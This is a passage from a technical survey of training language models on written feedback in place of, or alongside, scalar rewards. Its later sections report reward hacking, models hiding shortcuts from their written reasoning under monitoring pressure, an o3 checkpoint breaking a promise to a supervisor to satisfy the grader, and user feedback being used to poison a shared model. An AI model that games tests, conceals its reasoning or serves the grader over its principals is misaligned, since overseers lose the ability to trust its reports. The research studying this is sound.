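Real rewards, such as the results of Lin and colleagues' experiments, can be expensive. Good critiques can be too, so a developer may want to use only one of the two. Developers usually choose to train on rewards alone, though a few researchers have tried training on text alone.

### Training on praise and criticism

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train what they call a feedback-conditional policy. A model answers a question and a second model comments on the answer. The trainer then puts the comment in front of the question and fine-tunes the model to reproduce its answer:

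$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $c$ is the comment. Bad answers can stay in the data because criticism accompanies them. To get a good answer after training, the user includes praise such as "Correct and clear" in the prompt.

A model that fits this data perfectly follows Bayes' rule:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, y)$$

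The starting model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that answer $y$ receives comment $c$. Suppose the coding agent correctly includes `num_lines` in 2% of its search calls, and a reviewer praises 90% of those calls and 1% of the others. With praise in the prompt, the share of correct calls rises to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.0098), or 65%. Luo and colleagues then continue training online. The model answers with praise in its prompt, receives a new comment on each answer, and trains on the new pairs. In the example, each round multiplies the odds of a correct call by 90, so a second round would raise the share to 99%.

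If the reviewer praised every correct answer and no wrong one, the praised answers would follow the same distribution that reward filtering fits, so any advantage over the filter would have to come from the remaining comments. A comment such as "Correct but verbose" contains information that a pass mark doesn't. The formula also has the filter's main weakness, because praise can't raise a probability of zero. Luo and colleagues hope that the model will combine qualities it has seen in separate comments, as image generators combine words from different captions.

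They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GPT-5-nano wrote the comments and also gave the scores that GRPO used. Average accuracy in percent was:

| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Comments, fixed data | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
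| Comments, then online rounds | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Written feedback matched the reward here, but the reward was GPT-5-nano's rating of each answer, which is a weaker signal than a check against the correct answer. The result of 38.7 also depends on the training setup. With one update per batch instead of four, the same method reached 35.3, and that 3.4-point drop is more than ten times the method's lead over GRPO.

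The method also uses numbers indirectly. Luo and colleagues dropped questions that the model always or never answered correctly, picked one right and one wrong answer to each remaining question, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to collect the praise for later prompts. They also had to remove comments about length, because when the prompts included praise for concise answers, the answers got shorter each round and training became unstable.

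The comments were too brief and general for some other uses. A model trained only to predict them scored 9.1% on mathematics, far below the starting model. Song and colleagues got good results from predicting critiques, but their critiques were detailed and they also kept a reward objective.

### A coach for tasks without a checkable answer

The case for using text alone is stronger in writing and chat, where no program can check the answer. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write quality criteria for each of 7,500 real user requests. In their baseline, a judge model uses the criteria to score each answer from 1 to 10, and GRPO uses the score as the reward. In their own method, experiential learning, the same judge model acts as a coach and turns its assessment into general advice, such as "Ground abstract claims in concrete sensory details". A frozen copy of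 the starting model reads the advice, and the student trains to match that copy's token probabilities, much as in SDPO, with no score in the loss.

Advice scored higher in 18 of the 20 comparisons (two models, two coaches and five tests), tied in one and scored lower in one. The margins were small on held-out requests, between 0.3 and 1.4 points out of 100, and larger on WildBench, a separate test of difficult user requests, where OLMo-3-7B gained 5.4 and 5.9 points over the reward baseline. GRPO improved more than experiential learning on the requests used in training and less on new ones, which Ye and colleagues attribute to reward hacking (raising the score without improving the answers).

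Their ablation shows that much of the gain didn't depend on feedback at all. It used a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions:

| Training signal | Score on held-out requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Criteria only, no comment on the answer | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| Full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| One of ten fixed directives | 66.3 | 68.5 |
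| General advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |

A teacher given only the criteria produced 3.3 of the 3.8 points, although the criteria existed before the model wrote anything. The raw critique was less useful than the advice and hurt instruction following. Ye and colleagues think that a teacher given an evaluation starts to write like an evaluator, and that the student copies this.

They argue that a score can't distinguish between two answers that both get full marks, while advice can still improve both. This argument applies to open-ended work. In their toy example, where every output is either right or wrong, a reward of 0 or 1 led to nearly the same distribution as matching the target directly. A coding agent whose work has to pass tests is closer to the toy example, at least once it succeeds often enough for the reward to vary.

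### Text and rewards given equally often

Most comparisons of text with rewards are uneven because the agent gets comments on particular steps but only one number at the end. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) removes this difference. Its agent sees part of a simulated grid of rooms and has to fetch objects or put them next to each other. It learns by imitating demonstrations, two-thirds of which contain random mistakes followed by corrections. At the same moments in each demonstration, the same rules produce a reward, a sentence giving a judgement and the reason for it, or both. The agent receives this feedback as part of its input.

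| Feedback | Success on new kinds of task | Relative drop without error-free demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 19.9% |
| Rewards | 65.8% | 10.5% |
| Text | 62.8% | 10.0% |
| Both | 64.0% | 6.7% |

Agents could learn from mistakes with either kind of feedback, and combining the two did not significantly raise their success rate. Text did worse than rewards when objects appeared in unfamiliar places (13.8% against 19.7%). Using both did make agents more robust if they had also learned to predict the text. When McCallum and colleagues removed the text at test time or replaced it with random English sentences, these agents kept 70–80% of their performance, while the performance of agents trained on text alone collapsed. Adding only the rewards or only the prediction task did not have this effect.

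The result is hard to transfer to language models. The agent had about 90 million parameters and started from random weights, and a frozen encoder compressed each sentence into a single vector. The agent could learn that a certain vector tends to follow a bad move, but it lacked the knowledge of language needed to work out a correction it had never seen. SDPO and targeted guidance depend on that knowledge. The sentences also came from templates based on the same rules as the rewards, so they could add little information. The agent was trained by imitation and took the reward as an input rather than learning to maximise it.

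The experiment suggests that the timing of feedback explains part of text's advantage elsewhere. In a preliminary test by McCallum and colleagues, the agent did no better with only the original success-or-failure reward than with no reward. A developer who can score every step with a program may therefore need less text than one who can score only the outcome.

### How readily models accept wrong criticism

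The knowledge of language that lets a model use good feedback also lets it act on false feedback. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested this by telling a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. At three stages of training, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. At these rates, giving this message after every answer lowers a model's accuracy if the model was initially right more than about a fifth of the time. Unjustified criticism therefore does little harm to an agent that nearly always fails, and more harm as the agent improves.

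The apparent source of a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions in five languages, along with a claim that someone had picked a particular wrong option. Models that had answered correctly under a neutral prompt switched to that option 41.1% of the time when the claim was attributed to an expert, and 12.5% when it was attributed to a majority. The claims included no reasons, so a critique may have a different effect. Still, a trainer who introduces every hint as an expert's correction may be making the teacher more likely to accept wrong hints.

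Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Be My Tutor*, measured the damage inside a training method. They took versions of Qwen3-8B with strengths in different sciences and trained them in pairs. Each model commented on the other's answers, and the teacher for each student read these comments along with one of the student's correct attempts. The table shows how often a comment made the teacher abandon an answer that had been correct. "Strong" and "weak" refer to the tutor's scores on validation questions in both subjects:

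| Wrong answers among the student's eight | Strong tutor | Weak tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1.13% | 4.75% |
| 0–4 | 2.35% | 5.54% |
| 5–7 | 5.42% | 13.73% |
| 7 | 13.79% | 21.88% |

Overall, weak tutors turned correct answers into wrong ones 2.4 times as often as strong tutors did. Restricting weak tutors to their better subject reduced the ratio only to 1.4. Some comments weren't about the question, such as one that discussed the stability of materials in response to a problem about a damped oscillator.

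Byeon and colleagues therefore test both models before each round. For each model, they calculate how far it falls short of the better score in each subject, as a fraction of that score, and add up the results. A model with a total above 0.2 doesn't comment in that round. A program also discards comments whose key concept doesn't appear in the question. When a materials science specialist was paired with a physics specialist, this method raised the materials specialist's score in materials science from 65.1% to 70.5%. GRPO raised it to 67.8%, and SDPO without a partner lowered it to 62.2%.

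Validation scores can't reveal every weakness. The tutor and student may both misunderstand the same thing, and Tayal and colleagues note that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots. Many of the methods that need fewer resources use one model for both roles. Still, imperfect criticism has often been good enough. HINT worked despite its wrong diagnoses, and in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, self-written critiques gave a weaker signal than oracle critiques but achieved most of the oracle critiques' gain over GRPO.

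### Letting the reward overrule the text

Suppose the tool's developers remove `num_lines` again, but the trainer keeps inserting the old hint. The teacher still gives the comma 90% probability, although the call now works only with a closing bracket. If training maximises the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the teacher, the best probability $p$ for the comma satisfies

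$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\,e^{-1/\lambda}$$

when the correct call earns 1 and the obsolete one earns 0. Without any reward, the agent ends up at the teacher's 90%. At $\lambda = 1$, it still makes the obsolete call 77% of the time, and at $\lambda = 0.2$ it does so 6% of the time. This simple case has one decision, a fixed teacher and a reward that GRPO hasn't rescaled. It shows that adding a reward to a text loss doesn't guarantee that the reward wins. The text loss has to be weak enough, or has to fade out.

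In AHEAD, wrong written feedback can't reverse an update. In Song and colleagues' method, a critique that leads to a wrong revision wastes an attempt but gives the model nothing to imitate. SDPO and HINT, by contrast, have no reward term that could counteract wrong feedback.

A trainer can also use the reward to gate a teacher's signals. *EchoDistill* (2026) trains an audio model on noisy recordings, with a teacher that receives the clean versions. Its gate blocked 97.79% of the teacher signals that a check had identified as wrong. Blocking a wrong signal doesn't supply a correct one, so one would expect little gain on examples where the teacher was wrong. On those examples, the student was right 42.11% of the time, slightly less than with GRPO (43.30%). EchoDistill's overall lead over GRPO (62.99% to 61.54%) came from examples where the teacher was right.

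A reward isn't always the best way to decide which answers a student should learn from. In *GATES* (2026), a tutor that can read a source document answers each question several times, and the student learns from the answers only if they agree. Adding a reward for correct answers didn't improve benchmark results and lowered the student's accuracy on questions like those in training from 62% to 54%. One explanation in the paper is that the reward brought back answers that were correct but relied on the document, which the student can't see. However, checking for agreement doesn't catch a mistake that the tutor makes every time.

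*Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) uses the reward to improve the feedback text rather than to block bad text. A coach model reads an earlier attempt and writes advice, an actor model tries again with the advice, and the coach trains on the actor's reward. The trained coach did better than an untrained one in mathematics and text games. The actor's weights never change, so this doesn't replace the methods above, but a trained coach could supply the text for them.

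None of these checks works if the text and the reward share the same error. If a judge model is biased toward a confident tone, its critiques will recommend that tone and its scores will reward it, so the two signals will agree. Luo and colleagues took both signals from GPT-5-nano. In half of Ye and colleagues' settings, GPT-4o provided the feedback, wrote the criteria and performed the final evaluation, although a stronger evaluator confirmed the trends. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address bias in the feedback model, and neither experiment measures the harm from such bias. A developer who takes the reward from tests and the text from a model can at least expect their errors to differ.

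The reward can also mislead. A coding agent may pass the tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs, and a reviewer may correctly point this out. Training that always favours the reward over the written feedback would then reinforce the shortcut.

### Learning from users who may be hostile

An agent that learns from its users gets text from people whose aims the developer doesn't know. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO to ordinary conversations. The teacher reads the user's next message and rescores the reply that preceded it, without a judge or a reward. After training on 14,000 conversations from a collection selected for implicit feedback, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 14.0% to 15.5% on a set of hard mathematics and coding requests. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations,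 it reached 50.7% on AlpacaEval and fell to 13.4% on the hard requests.

Messages that had nothing to do with the reply produced almost no update, so the method is fairly robust to noise. But hostile messages can be entirely relevant, and Kleine Buening and colleagues say that the method can't by itself tell harmless signals from adversarial ones. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who wanted concise, casual answers, the trained model beat its starting version more than 85% of the time. A user who rewarded unsafe answers with friendly replies might change the model just as quickly, though the researchers didn't test this.

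The danger grows when many people share one model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single ordinary user's votes on answers could make a model trained on user feedback give false information to everyone. They studied only votes, but written comments probably pose at least as great a risk, since they can specify what the model should have written. A task reward would offer little protection, because most conversations don't have one. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the teacher's prompt, but this remains untested.

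### Readable feedback and what the model learns from it

One practical advantage of text feedback is that developers can read it before training on it. Luo and colleagues could trace their shrinking answers to praise for concision and remove it. A drifting score would not have shown them the cause. But reading the text doesn't reveal everything that training on it will change. In Kim and colleagues' study, the student stopped checking its work even though the correct solutions its teacher read contained no instruction to do so.

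A model's written reasoning is another source of readable text, and training can make it less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on this. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% rarer. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. If these figures all count the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

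Text feedback could do the same, although this is an inference rather than a finding. Frans and colleagues' distillation loss covered the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Suppose the hint is "do not write code that recognises the test inputs". The teacher will then assign a low probability to a sentence announcing that plan, and the student may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning while still carrying it out. Excluding the reasoning from the loss would avoid this direct pressure, but Frans and colleagues found that learning was unsteady when they did so. A developer could check for the problem by comparing the agent's solutions with its reasoning throughout training, as Google did.

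A model might also learn to serve the grader instead of the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking. Their Apollo Research and OpenAI study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

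| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The checkpoints come from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. Training a model to cheat on tests further strengthened the tendency to side with the grader. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

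Højmark and colleagues didn't study text feedback, and one can argue that it would have an effect in either direction. Critiques state the judge's criteria far more explicitly than scores do, and feedback modelling trains a model to predict those critiques, which could give it a more detailed picture of the grader to act on. But Ye and colleagues point out that distillation trains a model to match a teacher, not to find whatever earns the highest score. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to agents trained with rewards, with text and with both would show whether either argument holds.

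### What the second signal costs

Written feedback has to help more than sampling additional attempts would. At the coding agent's 5% success rate, doubling the group size from eight to 16 lowers the share of groups in which every attempt fails from 66% to 44%. Revising each of the eight attempts after a critique requires about the same amount of sampling. If 10% of the revisions succeed, independently of one another, the share of groups without a success falls to 29%. If only 5% succeed, the critiques help no more than further sampling would, and producing them takes extra resources. This was the case for Song and colleagues' starting model on two of the three puzzles.

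Distillation usually takes less compute because it rescores an existing attempt. Ye and colleagues spent most of their training time generating answers and calling the feedback model. Their reward baseline had to do both as well, and the teacher's extra pass added little time. When a program computes the reward, however, every call to the feedback model is extra computation. Tuning the weights and prompts also takes time, and published training times rarely include failed runs.

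The table compares each method's procedure with GRPO using a reward computed by a program. "Human writing" excludes the fixed prompts that every method needs.

| Method | Extra sampling | Extra forward passes | Judge or critic calls | Human writing | What needs tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward filtering | None | None | None | None | Threshold, how often to resample |
| Learning through Communication | None | Value estimates | GPT-4's messages on some tasks | None | Weight of the text loss |
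| Predicting tool outputs | None | None | None | None | Loss weight, which outputs to include |
| Feedback modelling | A revision per attempt in the experiments | One over each critique | One per attempt | None | Loss weight |
| Training on revised answers | One revision per attempt | One under the original prompt | One per attempt | None | Baseline |
| SDPO with error messages | None | One per attempt | None | None | How fast the teacher changes |
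| SDPO on user messages | None | One per reply | None | Users' own messages | Choice of conversations |
| OpenClaw-RL | None | One per candidate hint | Several votes per turn, plus hints | None | Loss weights, clipping, tokens compared |
| Experiential learning | None | One per answer | One per answer, plus criteria for each request | None | Form of the advice, teacher updates |
| HINT | Less: one attempt per task | One per diagnosed turn | One self-written diagnosis per attempt | None | Form of the diagnosis |
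| Targeted guidance | None | One per failed turn | Checks for each criterion | One hint per criterion | Loss weight, screening of hints |
| Text2Grad | None | Value estimates | One critique per answer, plus GPT-4o's examples | None | How much text to mark |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | A revised action per training step | None | A prediction and a target text per training step | None | When to stop before collapse |
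| Feedback-conditional policy | None | None | One comment per answer | None | Updates per batch, which comments to remove |
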